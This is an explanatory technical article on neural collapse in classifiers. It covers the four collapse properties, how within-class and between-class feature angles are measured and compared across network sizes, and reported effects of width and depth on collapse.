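# Neural collapse and network size: how within-class and between-class feature angles change as classifiers grow wider and deeper

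## What is neural collapse, and in what ways can a classifier grow?

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that appears in the last layers of a neural network classifier when training continues long after the network has learned to label its training examples correctly. The network's feature vectors for examples of one class converge towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out until every pair is separated by the same angle. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named the pattern and measured it in standard image classifiers. They did not systematically vary network size, and its effect is still unsettled. Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, call the way depth, width and data shape neural collapse "an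 open question". One difficulty is that "size" covers several quantities, which may affect the geometry differently.

### Features, class means and classifier weights

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of K classes. A deep classifier has two parts. A stack of layers turns the input x into a list of d numbers, the penultimate feature h(x). A final linear layer, the head, holds a weight vector wₖ of length d and a number bₖ, the bias, for each class. The head computes a score wₖ·h(x) + bₖ for each class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. During training, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss penalises probability assigned to the wrong classes.

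Angles matter here because a score is large when the feature points in nearly the same direction as the weight vector. The within-class angle is the angle between the features of two inputs from the same class, and the between-class angle is the angle between the features of two inputs from different classes.

Suppose the training set has n inputs per class. The average of a class's features is its class mean μₖ, and the average over all classes is the global mean μ. Subtracting the global mean from a class mean gives the centred class mean, mₖ = μₖ − μ. Centring moves the origin to the global mean, which changes the angles between points but not the distances. Much confusion about neural collapse comes from comparing angles measured before centring with angles measured after it.

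### The four properties

Papyan and his co-authors broke the pattern into four properties, which a network approaches as training goes on:

- NC1, variability collapse. Each feature moves to its class mean, so the within-class covariance Σ_W, which records how features scatter around their own class means, vanishes: Σ_W → 0.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex equiangular tight frame (simplex ETF). The centred class means become equally long, and every pair reaches the same, widest possible angle: cos(mⱼ, mₖ) → −1/(K−1) for all j ≠ k.
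- NC3, self-duality. The weight vectors line up with the centred class means, with one scale factor α shared by all classes: wₖ → α mₖ.
- NC4, nearest class mean. The head ends up choosing the class whose mean lies closest to the feature: argmaxₖ (wₖ·h + bₖ) → argminₖ ‖h − μₖ‖.

The last property follows from the others once the biases are those of an optimal head. The squared distance from h to μₖ equals ‖h − μ‖² − 2(h − μ)·mₖ + ‖mₖ‖². The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last, by NC2. The closest mean is therefore the one with the largest product (h − μ)·mₖ, and by NC3 the head also picks the class with the largest product.

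All four properties are limits. Kothapalli's review *Neural Collapse* (2022) counts a network as collapsed when numerical measures of all four tend to zero. A real network stops some distance short of these limits, and that distance could differ between a small network and a large one.

### How the pattern came to light

The 2020 study trained three families of image classifier: VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers; ResNet, which adds shortcut connections around groups of layers; and DenseNet, which connects layers more densely still. It used seven datasets, from MNIST's handwritten digits to ImageNet's photographs in a thousand categories. The team trimmed some datasets so that every class had the same number of examples, and did not augment the images with random crops, flips and the like. For each pairing of network and dataset, they tried 10 learning rates on ImageNet or 25 elsewhere,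 which made 480 trained models in all. From each pairing they kept the model with the lowest test error in the last epoch (pass through the training data).

The experiment trained networks for unusually long, 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. Papyan and colleagues call the period after the training error first reaches zero the terminal phase of training. Since some datasets contain mislabelled images that a network may never fit, in practice they started the phase at 99.6% training accuracy on ImageNet and 99.9% elsewhere. The loss can still fall after the error reaches zero, because the network can grow more confident in its correct answers. During this phase the within-class scatter kept shrinking, the angles between class means kept becoming more equal, and the head and the nearest-class-mean rule disagreed on fewer and fewer test images.

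A classifier can reach zero training error without reaching neural collapse. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained with cross-entropy alone for 600 epochs. Training accuracy reached 100% by epoch 10, but the ratio of within-class to between-class variance never fell below 0.076, above the 0.01 threshold that Rupa set for collapse in most of the networks. Collapse occurred only after Rupa switched to a squared-error loss. This does not contradict the 2020 study, which used stochastic gradient descent where Rupa used Adam. Together, the two results mean that any statement about how collapsed a network of a given size is should include how it was trained.

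The 2020 study provides little evidence about the effect of network size because its team chose each network's depth by trial and error to suit the difficulty of the dataset. They used an 18-layer ResNet for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and a 152-layer one for ImageNet. Since depth and dataset changed together, nobody can separate their effects using those results.

### The simplex and its angles

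The squared length of the sum of K unit vectors equals K plus the cosines of all K(K−1) ordered pairs. Since a squared length cannot be negative, the average cosine is at least −1/(K−1), so the pairs cannot all be further apart than that. Equally spaced vectors that sum to zero reach this bound. If every pair has the same cosine c, taking the dot product of the sum with any one of the vectors gives 0 = 1 + (K−1)c, so c = −1/(K−1). *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) uses the same step to derive this value.

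With three classes the cosine is −1/2 and the angle is 120 degrees, like the angle between lines from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. Four classes form a tetrahedron, with an angle of 109.5 degrees. With more classes the angle falls quickly towards a right angle, to 96.4 degrees for ten classes, 90.6 for a hundred and 90.06 for a thousand. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the ideal geometry therefore differs from orthogonality by only 0.06 degrees. A larger network cannot raise the average angle between a thousand classes visibly above 90 degrees. If it separates some pairs better, those pairs must have been less than 90 degrees apart before.

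Centred class means always sum to zero, so if they are equally long, the average cosine between pairs is −1/(K−1) however unevenly the classes are spread. The test of NC2 is therefore whether the cosine is the same for every pair, and Papyan and colleagues tracked the standard deviation of the cosines across pairs.

A simplex ETF of K vectors fits in a d-dimensional feature space exactly when d ≥ K−1, because the vectors sum to zero and span K−1 dimensions. A triangle fits in a plane, a tetrahedron needs three dimensions, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes need at least 999. The formal definition in the 2020 paper requires d ≥ K, which is convenient for the algebra but one more dimension than necessary. When d is smaller than K−1, the classes must settle into some other arrangement. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) gives language models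 as a common example, since every item in the vocabulary is a class.

### Why raw features stop at 90 degrees

In many networks, the angle between two raw features cannot exceed 90 degrees, however long the network trains. This is because of the ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The ResNet design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) applies a ReLU after the last addition, then averages each channel over the image to produce the feature h(x). Every entry of h(x) is therefore zero or more, so the dot product of two features, and hence their cosine, cannot be negative. The angle is exactly 90 degrees only when no entry is positive in both features.

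Orthogonal class means are consistent with NC2, because NC2 concerns centred means. If three classes have features (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), each pair is at 90 degrees and the global mean is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Subtracting that mean gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and its two other permutations, and any two of these have cosine −1/2, which is 120 degrees. For any number of classes K, equally long, mutually orthogonal class means become an exact simplex ETF after centring.

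Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that a network with one hidden ReLU layer ends with orthogonal class means when training starts from small weights and inputs correlate positively within a class and negatively across classes. *Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss* (2023) finds the same arrangement for ReLU features under a loss that directly pulls same-class features together. In the network that Min and colleagues studied, features of one class end up pointing the same way but may differ in length. The within-class angle therefore goes to zero while some within-class variance can remain, so the angle can indicate complete collapse even when NC1, strictly defined, does not hold.

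### Four ways to grow

A "larger" classifier can have a greater hidden width N (the number of units or channels in each hidden layer), feature dimension d, depth L (the number of layers), or parameter count (the total number of trainable weights). In the simplest network, where every hidden layer has the same width and the last one supplies the feature, N and d are the same number. In practical architectures, they can be set separately.

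In the ResNet family, depth and feature dimension d sometimes change together. He and colleagues gave their 18- and 34-layer networks a feature dimension of 512 and their 50-, 101- and 152-layer networks one of 2,048. Going from 18 to 34 layers, or from 50 to 101, adds depth without changing d. Going from 34 to 50 adds depth and also quadruples d, through a wide extra layer at the end of each block. On ImageNet, that step also crosses the simplex condition, which requires d to be at least 999. A plot of collapse against depth across the family would therefore mix the two changes.

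Widened networks mix them in another way. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, multiplied the channels of a thin ResNet by a factor k, which gives a feature dimension of 64k. The number of parameters grows in proportion to depth but with the square of k. In their notation, WRN-40-4 has 40 layers and k = 4:

| Network | Layers | Feature dimension | Parameters | Room for a simplex of 100 classes (d ≥ 99) |
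|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-40-1 | 40 | 64 | 0.6 million | no |
| WRN-40-2 | 40 | 128 | 2.2 million | yes |
| WRN-40-4 | 40 | 256 | 8.9 million | yes |
| WRN-16-8 | 16 | 512 | 11.0 million | yes |
| WRN-40-8 | 40 | 512 | 35.7 million | yes |
| WRN-28-10 | 28 | 640 | 36.5 million | yes |

WRN-40-4 and WRN-16-8 have similar parameter counts, but WRN-40-4 is more than twice as deep and WRN-16-8 has twice the feature dimension. Parameter count would therefore not explain a difference in their feature angles.

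The four are likely to act differently. Feature dimension limits which arrangements of features are possible. Dimensions beyond K−1 allow no wider equal angle between classes. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) reduced d to K in an 18-layer ResNet, with the head fixed as a simplex ETF, and saved over 20% of memory without losing test performance. Hidden width affects how freely the earlier layers can place each feature. Much of the theory of neural collapse assumes they can do so with complete freedom, which is more plausible for a very large network than for a small one.

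Each added layer can tighten the classes a little more. In the simplified networks that Gawade and colleagues analyse, which have no non-linearities such as ReLU, every layer reduces the ratio of within-class to between-class variance by the same factor. For wide networks, the total reduction depends only on the ratio of depth to width, L/N. Collapse therefore increases with depth and decreases with width. Doubling both leaves the reduction unchanged but multiplies the number of hidden weights by about eight, so parameter count is almost no guide to the geometry of these networks. The result also relies on strong assumptions about the data, so it does not predict how a ResNet would behave.

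Outside research on neural collapse, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found that wide and deep networks differ even at equal accuracy. On ImageNet, wide ResNets did slightly better on scenes and deep ones on consumer goods. Large networks also developed a long run of hidden layers with nearly identical representations. Narrower networks developed it too when the training set was smaller, so the effect of a network's size depends on how much data it is trained on.

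A network's size can also change how quickly it collapses without changing the end state. In Rupa's experiments, depth and width changed the epoch at which collapse occurred, but the average feature length at that point stayed nearly constant for a given type of network and dataset. Two networks compared at the same epoch may therefore differ only because one is closer to collapse.

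## How are within-class and between-class angles measured, and can they be compared across model sizes?

The most direct way to measure neural collapse is to average the angles between pairs of features. Many papers instead report a ratio of variances, which a simple formula converts into an approximate angle. The choice matters when comparing networks of different sizes, because some measures change with the dimension or norm of the feature vectors even when every angle stays the same.

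### Averaging the angles

Pan and Cao (2023), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, defined two averages:

- the within-class cosine of class k is the average of cos(h, h′) over all pairs of features h and h′ from class k;
- the between-class cosine of classes j and k is the average of cos(h, h′) over all pairs with h from class j and h′ from class k.

In a collapsed network, the within-class cosine is 1 for every class, and the between-class cosine is −1/(K−1) for every pair. Pan and Cao chose cosines because most other measures are easy to interpret only when they reach zero. A within-class cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, while a variance ratio of 0.3 is hard to picture. However, cosines don't measure any remaining spread in the lengths of a class's features.

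Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions*, rescale the same averages to run from 0 to 1. Their compactness score is (1 + mean within-class cosine)/2, and their separability score is (1 − mean between-class cosine)/2. They argue that distances in an unbounded feature space do not allow a fair comparison between models. For example, doubling the length of every feature and halving the head weights doubles every distance between features but leaves the angles and the class scores for every input unchanged.

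The separability score has a narrow useful range when there are many classes. Features at right angles score 0.5. A perfect simplex scores 0.556 with ten classes but only 0.5005 with a thousand.

Wang, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Get the Best of Both Worlds*, subtracted the global mean from every feature, then averaged the angles themselves, in degrees. They trained a variant of the 50-layer ResNet to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, and its training features from the same class were still 60 degrees apart on average.

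### Variance ratios

The other measures of NC1 use two covariance matrices. The within-class covariance Σ_W is the average of (h − μₖ)(h − μₖ)ᵀ over all features, and the between-class covariance Σ_B is the average of mₖmₖᵀ over all classes. The trace of a matrix, written Tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries, so Tr(Σ_W) is the average squared distance from a feature to its class mean, and Tr(Σ_B) is the average squared length of a centred class mean.

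The trace ratio, ρ = Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), divides the total within-class variance by the total between-class variance. It has no units and does not change when the whole feature space is scaled or rotated. Gawade and colleagues use it in their depth-width law in place of the measure from the original 2020 study.

That original measure is Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/K. Σ_B† is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B, which inverts Σ_B along the directions in which the class means differ and is zero along all others. Papyan and colleagues describe the measure as an inverse signal-to-noise ratio. It compares the scatter in each direction with the spread of the class means in that direction, and leaves out scatter in directions where the means do not differ. This suits classification but makes the value depend on the feature dimension d.

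Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, show the dependence for the simplest case, in which both covariances are the same in every direction. The original measure then equals the trace ratio ρ times d/K. This case requires the K centred class means to vary along all d dimensions, which is possible only if d ≤ K−1. Most image classifiers have more dimensions than classes. If their class means form a simplex and the within-class scatter spreads evenly over all d dimensions, only a fraction (K−1)/d of the scatter lies in the directions that the means span, and the measure equals ρ(K−1)²/(Kd), or roughly ρK/d. With ten classes, raising d from 512 to 2,048 would make the network look four times more collapsed with no change in its angles. With far more classes than dimensions, the same increase would make it look four times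 less collapsed.

Real covariances are much less even than this. Kornblith and colleagues trained 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet with nine different losses and regularisers. For softmax cross-entropy, they measured 21.2, while the even-covariance formula gives about 3.8. The pseudo-inverse divides by the variance of the class means, so it inflates scatter along directions in which the means barely differ. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Networks trained with dropout (randomly silencing features during training) were more collapsed than those trained with a sigmoid loss according to the variance shares, but less collapsed according to the original measure, which was 9.7 for dropout and 7.0 for sigmoid.

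Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, introduced a measure that works on pairs of classes, the class-distance normalized variance (CDNV):

CDNV(j, k) = (Varⱼ + Varₖ) / (2‖μⱼ − μₖ‖²)

Varₖ is the average squared distance of class k's features from their mean. Averaging the CDNV over all pairs of classes gives one number for the network. When the class means form a simplex, every squared distance between them is 2K/(K−1) times the squared length of a centred mean, so the average CDNV equals ρ(K−1)/(2K), about half the trace ratio. When the classes are unevenly spaced, the closest pairs dominate the average because the CDNV divides by the squared distance between means. Two similar dog breeds can therefore raise the average CDNV a lot while hardly affecting the trace ratio.

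Kornblith and colleagues use a class-separation index, R², built from cosine distances (one minus the cosine):

R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance over all pairs)

The index, R², is 0 when classes overlap completely and 1 when each class has a single direction of its own. They prove that, with equal class sizes, R² is the between-class share of total variance after every feature is scaled to length one. For such features, the trace ratio is therefore 1/R² − 1. Their softmax networks had an R² of 0.349, which gives a trace ratio of 1.87, and their squared-error networks had an R² of 0.845, which gives 0.18.

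This index, R², also corrects for the common direction that raw features often share, which makes them all look similar. It equals (a − t)/(1 − t), where a is the average same-class cosine and t is the average cosine over all pairs. If raw features have a = 0.8 and t = 0.6, the same-class angle appears to be 37 degrees, but R² is 0.5, which corresponds to 60 degrees once the shared direction is removed. For the softmax networks, subtracting the global mean first changed R² only from 0.349 to 0.347.

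### From a trace ratio to an angle

A centred feature is the sum of its centred class mean mₖ and a deviation ε from that mean. Suppose that all the means have the same length s, and that the deviations have average squared length w², so that ρ = w²/s². In a space of many dimensions, deviations that scatter widely are nearly at right angles to each other and to the means. The dot product of two features from the same class is then about s², because the other terms nearly vanish, and each feature has squared length s² + w². Dividing gives

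cos(same class) ≈ s²/(s² + w²) = 1/(1 + ρ).

If the class means form a simplex, features from different classes have dot product −s²/(K−1), so their cosine is about −1/((K−1)(1 + ρ)). Some papers instead report the angle between a feature and its own class mean. Its cosine is 1/√(1 + ρ), so this angle is smaller than the angle between two features from the same class.

| Trace ratio | Angle between same-class features | Angle between a feature and its class mean | Angle between features of different classes (ten classes) |
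|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85° | 72° | 90.6° |
| 1 | 60° | 45° | 93.2° |
| 0.1 | 25° | 18° | 95.8° |
| 0.01 | 8° | 6° | 96.3° |
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 96.4° |

As the trace ratio ρ falls from 10 to zero, the within-class angle shrinks by 85 degrees, while the between-class angle grows by less than six. When ρ is small, the within-class angle is about √(2ρ) radians, so a tenfold drop in ρ only reduces the angle to about a third. Plotting the trace ratio on a logarithmic scale can make a modest change in angle look large.

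Wang and colleagues reported both R² and the average angle for ten versions of the same network with different losses and heads, so their measurements can be used to check the formula. Since 1/(1 + ρ) equals R², the formula predicts an angle of arccos(R²). For the softmax network, it predicts 60.3 degrees, and they measured 60.1. The largest error among the ten was 1.3 degrees. In nine of them, the measured angle was smaller than predicted, as expected, because the average of several acute angles is never larger than the angle that corresponds to their average cosine.

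The formula fails when the scatter lies in only a few directions. In the shallow ReLU networks of Min and colleagues, for example, the angle reaches zero but the trace ratio need not. The formula also gives only an average when class means differ in length, because a class with a shorter mean and the same scatter has wider angles.

The angles depend heavily on the training recipe. Kornblith and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both trained softmax networks on ImageNet with 50 layers and 2,048-dimensional features, but their R² values were 0.349 and 0.495, which correspond to same-class angles of about 70 and 60 degrees. Kornblith and colleagues also changed only the temperature of a cosine-based loss, which raised R² from 0.236 to 0.770 and reduced the same-class angle from about 76 to 40 degrees. With ordinary softmax, R² peaked early in training and then fell.

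### Equal spacing and alignment with the head

For NC2, besides the standard deviation of the cosines between centred class means, Papyan and colleagues tracked the average gap between each cosine and −1/(K−1), and the variation in the lengths of the means. Gawade and colleagues combine the cosines into one number by subtracting the ideal cosine matrix from the measured one and taking the square root of the sum of squared entries. This sum has K² terms, so the number grows with the number of classes. It can be used to compare networks of different sizes on one dataset, but not across datasets.

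Papyan and colleagues measured NC3 by scaling the matrix of head weights and the matrix of centred class means to unit norm and taking the squared distance between them. This distance equals 2 − 2c, where c is the cosine between the two matrices, each treated as one long vector. A value of 0 means perfect alignment and 2 means none. The softmax networks of Kornblith and colleagues had a distance of 0.918, or a cosine of 0.54. Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) on the head reduced the distance to 0.328, or a cosine of 0.84.

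Gawade and colleagues instead average the cosine between each class's weight vector and its centred mean, and subtract the result from one. They take the weight vectors from a new linear classifier fitted to the features by ridge regression, so their measure describes the classifier the features would support, not the head the network learned. They also centre the weight vectors. This is a sensible precaution with a trained head too, because adding the same vector to every row of the head shifts all the scores equally and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but changes the uncentred cosines.

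NC4 is the share of images on which the head and the nearest-class-mean rule choose the same class, so measuring it requires no angles. This share depends partly on accuracy, since two rules that are each right on 95% of images must agree on at least 90% of them, whatever the geometry. Larger networks are often more accurate, so they can show higher agreement without being more collapsed.

### Random directions approach 90 degrees

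Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. If the first unit vector lies along one axis, its cosine with the second is the second vector's coordinate on that axis. The squares of the second vector's d coordinates add up to one, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d.

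At d = 64, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.125, so typical angles are within about 7 degrees of a right angle. At d = 1,024, the standard deviation is 0.031, and typical angles are within 2 degrees. A wider network can therefore have between-class angles that are closer to 90 degrees and more nearly equal without having learned anything about the classes, so comparisons of spacing across widths need to account for this random baseline.

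In the softmax networks of Kornblith and colleagues, the cosines between the 1,000 centred class means had a standard deviation of 0.119, about five times the 0.022 expected for random directions in 2,048 dimensions. The class means were therefore less evenly spaced than chance, presumably because similar categories stayed close together. In the squared-error networks, the standard deviation was 0.011, half the random value, so high dimension alone cannot explain their even spacing.

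Raw ReLU features have a different baseline because they cannot be negative. If each entry is a normally distributed number with mean zero and its negative values set to zero, the cosine between two random vectors approaches 1/π, or about 0.32, as d grows, which is an angle of about 71 degrees. A between-class angle of 80 degrees is therefore wider than chance for raw features but narrower than chance for centred features, whose baseline is 90 degrees.

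Trained features rarely use all their dimensions equally, and when random vectors are concentrated in a few directions, the spread of their cosines is larger than 1/√d. A stricter baseline draws random points with the same covariance as the real features. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, applied such a control to language models and found that random points reproduced most of the apparent separation between groups of words.

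### Centring fixes the average angle between classes

If the centred means of K classes all have the same length, the average cosine between pairs of them is always −1/(K−1). The centred means sum to zero, so the K squared lengths and K(K−1) dot products in the squared length of that sum must cancel.

This average can be the same for overlapping classes as for evenly spaced ones. For example, four classes could have centred means (1,0), (1,0), (−1,0) and (−1,0). The first two classes coincide, as do the last two, so no classifier could tell them apart. Two of the six pairs have cosine 1 and four have cosine −1, so the average is −1/3, the same as for a regular tetrahedron. The standard deviation of the cosines differs, at 0.94 for the overlapping classes and zero for the tetrahedron.

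Abrahao, who proves the identity, retracted an earlier claim of simplex geometry in language models that relied on this average. He found that random groupings scored as well or better. The identity is only approximate when class sizes differ and the global mean gives larger classes more weight.

A similar constraint applies to individual features. If centred features all have about the same length, the cosines over all pairs average roughly zero, so the average between-class cosine must be about −1/(K−1) times the average within-class cosine. Reporting both averages therefore adds almost no information beyond reporting one. The variation among between-class cosines is still informative, including how close the closest pair of classes lies. Pan and Cao's theorem avoids the problem because it bounds the cosine for most individual pairs, not the average over them.

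### When a measure depends on feature length

CDNV has no units because its numerator and denominator are both squared lengths. Some researchers use a modified version that divides by the squared distance between the class means a second time. Doubling every feature leaves the angles and the standard CDNV unchanged, but it multiplies the variances by four and the modified denominator by sixteen, so the modified CDNV falls to a quarter of its value.

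If the entries of a feature keep the same typical size as the network widens, the feature's squared length grows in proportion to its dimension d. Going from 64 to 1,024 dimensions would then cut the modified CDNV sixteenfold even if the angles stayed the same. Abrahao found that a factor of 64 in a supposed 145-fold improvement with language-model size came from the difference in feature dimension. Under the standard CDNV, the trend was flat or slightly reversed.

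Σ_W alone has the same problem. Its convergence to zero defines NC1, but its size in a network that has not fully collapsed depends on the scale of the features.

### Training images and test images

Papyan and colleagues measured NC1, NC2 and NC3 on training images. For NC4 they used test images, comparing each test feature with the class means of the training features. Most later work also measures angles on training data. These angles describe how the network has arranged examples it has already fitted, and the features of test images are usually more scattered.

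Galanti and colleagues proved a bound on the difference for CDNV. With high probability, for any pair of classes,

CDNV (unseen images) ≤ (CDNV (training images) + B)(1 + A)².

The terms A and B depend on how much a class's average feature and average squared feature length differ between the training sample and the full population. They typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training images per class. Galanti and colleagues' estimate for ReLU networks also depends on how flexible the network is, so a larger network could have a wider gap, but the estimate is an upper bound and doesn't show whether it does.

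They trained wide ResNets and plain convolutional networks on 5 to 60 classes. CDNV fell during training on both the training images and the test images of those classes. It stayed much higher on classes the networks had never seen in three of the four datasets.

Test error alone limits how collapsed the test features can be. Suppose a ten-class network has collapsed completely on its training images, so its training trace ratio is zero. On test images, 95% land exactly on their own class mean and the other 5% land on the mean of a random wrong class. The misplaced images pull each class's test mean towards the centre, to 0.944 of the training mean's length. The between-class variance is then 0.944² = 0.892 of the total, the within-class variance is the remaining 0.108, and the test trace ratio is 0.108/0.892 = 0.12. With a 1% error rate it would be 0.02. Real networks put many doubtful images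 between the class means, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that a more accurate network can look several times more collapsed on test images even when the training geometry is identical.

Sample size adds a smaller distortion. A class mean computed from a few images lies closer to those images than the true mean does, which lowers the measured scatter within classes and raises the measured spread of the class means. If the true trace ratio were 1, the measured ratio would be about 0.67 with five images per class and about 0.96 with fifty. ImageNet's validation set has fifty images per class, so the effect there is slight, but it can matter for small test sets.

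The table below applies to networks trained with the same loss, schedule and dataset, and measured on the same split of the data.

| Measure | What it captures | Does it compare across network sizes? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean within-class cosine; compactness score (Pan and Cao; Li and colleagues) | How nearly the features of a class point the same way, regardless of length | Yes, after centring |
| Mean between-class cosine; separability score | For raw features, mostly the direction they all share; for centred features, little beyond the within-class cosine | Poorly; values for individual pairs are more useful |
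| Original covariance measure (Papyan and colleagues) | Scatter along the directions in which class means differ | Only at equal feature dimension |
| Trace ratio (Gawade and colleagues) | Total scatter relative to the spread of the class means | Yes |
| CDNV (Galanti and colleagues) | Scatter relative to distance for each pair of classes, with most weight on close pairs | Yes |
| CDNV divided by a further squared distance | Scatter mixed with feature length | No |
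| Class-separation index R² (Kornblith and colleagues) | Share of variance between classes, for features of length one | Yes, with or without centring |
| Average cosine between centred class means | Almost nothing when the means are equally long | No |
| Spread of cosines between centred class means | How unequal the angles between classes are | Yes, against the random baseline of 1/√d |
| Weight-to-mean cosine or distance | Alignment of the head with the class means | Yes, with both sets of vectors centred |
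| Agreement with the nearest-mean rule | Whether the head decides as the nearest-mean rule would | Only at similar accuracy |

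## What happens to the angles when a classifier is made wider or deeper?

Widening an image classifier makes its features cluster to a given tightness sooner in training, and deepening it can make them cluster more tightly by the end of long training. Most of the evidence comes from datasets of small images with ten classes. Few researchers have reported the angles, so readers usually have to infer them from the trace ratio. Changing the training recipe can affect the angles more than changing the network's size.

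### Wider networks reach the same angle sooner

Rupa ran the clearest sweep of width, training fully connected networks with five equally wide hidden ReLU layers to classify MNIST digits, with three random seeds per width. Each network trained for 200 epochs with cross-entropy and then switched to squared error, with the same weight decay throughout. Rupa recorded the first epoch at which the trace ratio on the training images fell below 0.01, which corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees between features of the same class.

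| Hidden width | Epoch at which the trace ratio fell below 0.01 | Epochs after the switch to squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 383 ± 15 | 183 |
| 256 | 327 ± 12 | 127 |
| 512 | 310 ± 10 | 110 |
| 1,024 | 257 ± 12 | 57 |

An eightfold increase in width cut the number of epochs to collapse by a third, counted from the start of training. But the first 200 epochs were the same for every network, and none collapsed before the switch. Counted from the switch, the widest network collapsed more than three times as fast as the narrowest. The differences between the middle widths in the table are less certain. In two other experiments with the same settings, the network of width 512 took 297 and 287 epochs, so repeated runs of one size differ by about as much as widths 256 and 512 do.

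Rupa's result concerns only speed, because the recorded epoch is defined as the one at which each network reached about 8 degrees. If all the networks had stopped at epoch 300, the widest would probably have been tighter than 8 degrees and the narrowest looser, which might have suggested that width tightens the features. But the narrow network also reached 8 degrees, 83 epochs later. Rupa does not tabulate any angles or how far each network went after crossing the threshold, so the final geometry could be the same at every width. The sweep therefore does not test the depth-width law of Gawade and colleagues, which predicts that wide linear networks end up less collapsed.

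Some theoretical results suggest that width matters only up to a point. Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, studied when collapse is the best solution for small ReLU networks. For two-layer networks, their condition depends on the data's dimension, the number of samples and how clearly the classes differ in the raw data, but not on width. For three-layer networks, collapse is the best solution if the first layer is wide enough.

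Feature length changed little with width. At the moment of collapse, the average length was 1.24 at width 128 and 1.08 at width 1,024. If the entries of a feature had kept the same typical size, the length would have grown by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Rupa explains why it didn't with a simplified calculation for squared error, where the target score is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the features and the head weights both form a simplex, weight decay makes them equally long, and the best common length is then close to √((K−1)/K), which is 0.95 for K = 10 classes. This length doesn't depend on width or feature dimension. Rupa also multiplied the features by 0.3 or by 3 at the switch, and training brought them back to a length of about 1.1 each time.

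### Wider networks also fit random labels better

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of width on CIFAR-10 after replacing every label with a random one, so that images with the same label had nothing in common. They trained a four-layer fully connected network and an 18-layer ResNet, each at several widths. The wider networks fitted more of the random labels, and their features were more collapsed. Similarity between the images cannot explain this, so a network that collapses on random labels must be flexible enough to move almost any image to almost any point in feature space.

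The experiment does not separate the effect of width from the effect of fitting the labels better, because training errors alone increase the spread of features within each class. By the arithmetic used earlier for test images, a ten-class network that put 20% of its training images on the means of random wrong classes, and the rest exactly on their own class means, would have a trace ratio of 0.65 and a same-class angle of about 53 degrees. If a wider network put every training image exactly on its own class mean, both values would be zero. Testing whether width has its own effect would require comparing networks of different widths that fit the training set equally well.

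The choice of measure also complicates the comparison. Zhu and colleagues used the original covariance measure, which can fall as the feature dimension rises even when no angle changes, and their wider networks had feature vectors with more dimensions. They also plotted how evenly the head weights were spaced and how well they lined up with the class means, neither of which depends on the feature dimension in the way the covariance measure does.

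Zhu and colleagues found collapse even in ResNets whose feature dimension equalled the number of classes, so collapse does not require a long feature vector. This suggests that a wide network's extra freedom comes mainly from its hidden layers.

### Deeper networks can be slower and still end up tighter

Rupa also varied the number of hidden layers, with width fixed at 512 and everything else as before:

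| Hidden layers | Trace ratio that counted as collapse | Equivalent same-class angle | Epoch reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 18° | 273 ± 67 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 18° | 250 ± 35 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 8° | 297 ± 12 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 8° | 340 ± 10 |

Rupa concludes that networks of intermediate depth collapse fastest, but the table does not support this because the two shallow networks had an easier target, 0.05 instead of 0.01. The five-layer network must have passed 0.05 before reaching 0.01, but Rupa does not report when. Only the five-layer and seven-layer networks are directly comparable, and the seven-layer network took 43 epochs longer.

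Shallow networks stalled at trace ratios between 0.03 and 0.08, or angles of roughly 14 to 22 degrees, so Rupa had to relax the criterion to record any collapse at all. The networks with five and seven layers both reached 8 degrees. In this experiment, greater depth made the final angles smaller, even though the deepest network took the longest to get there.

*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) reports the same trend in much longer training runs. The paper compares separately trained ResNets and transformers with 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34 blocks, all with a hidden dimension of 64. Each network trained with cross-entropy for 5,000 epochs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or IMDB film reviews, with five seeds per setting. As depth grew, the trace ratio, the spacing of the head weights and the alignment between features and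 head weights all moved closer to collapse. Beyond a certain depth, each doubling of depth cut these measures by a roughly constant factor, most clearly in the ResNets.

The paper's alignment measure is one minus the average cosine between each training feature and the weight vector of its class, so it depends directly on the angle between them. The paper shows this measure only as curves on a logarithmic scale. As with the trace ratio, a tenfold fall in the measure shrinks a small angle only to about a third of its size.

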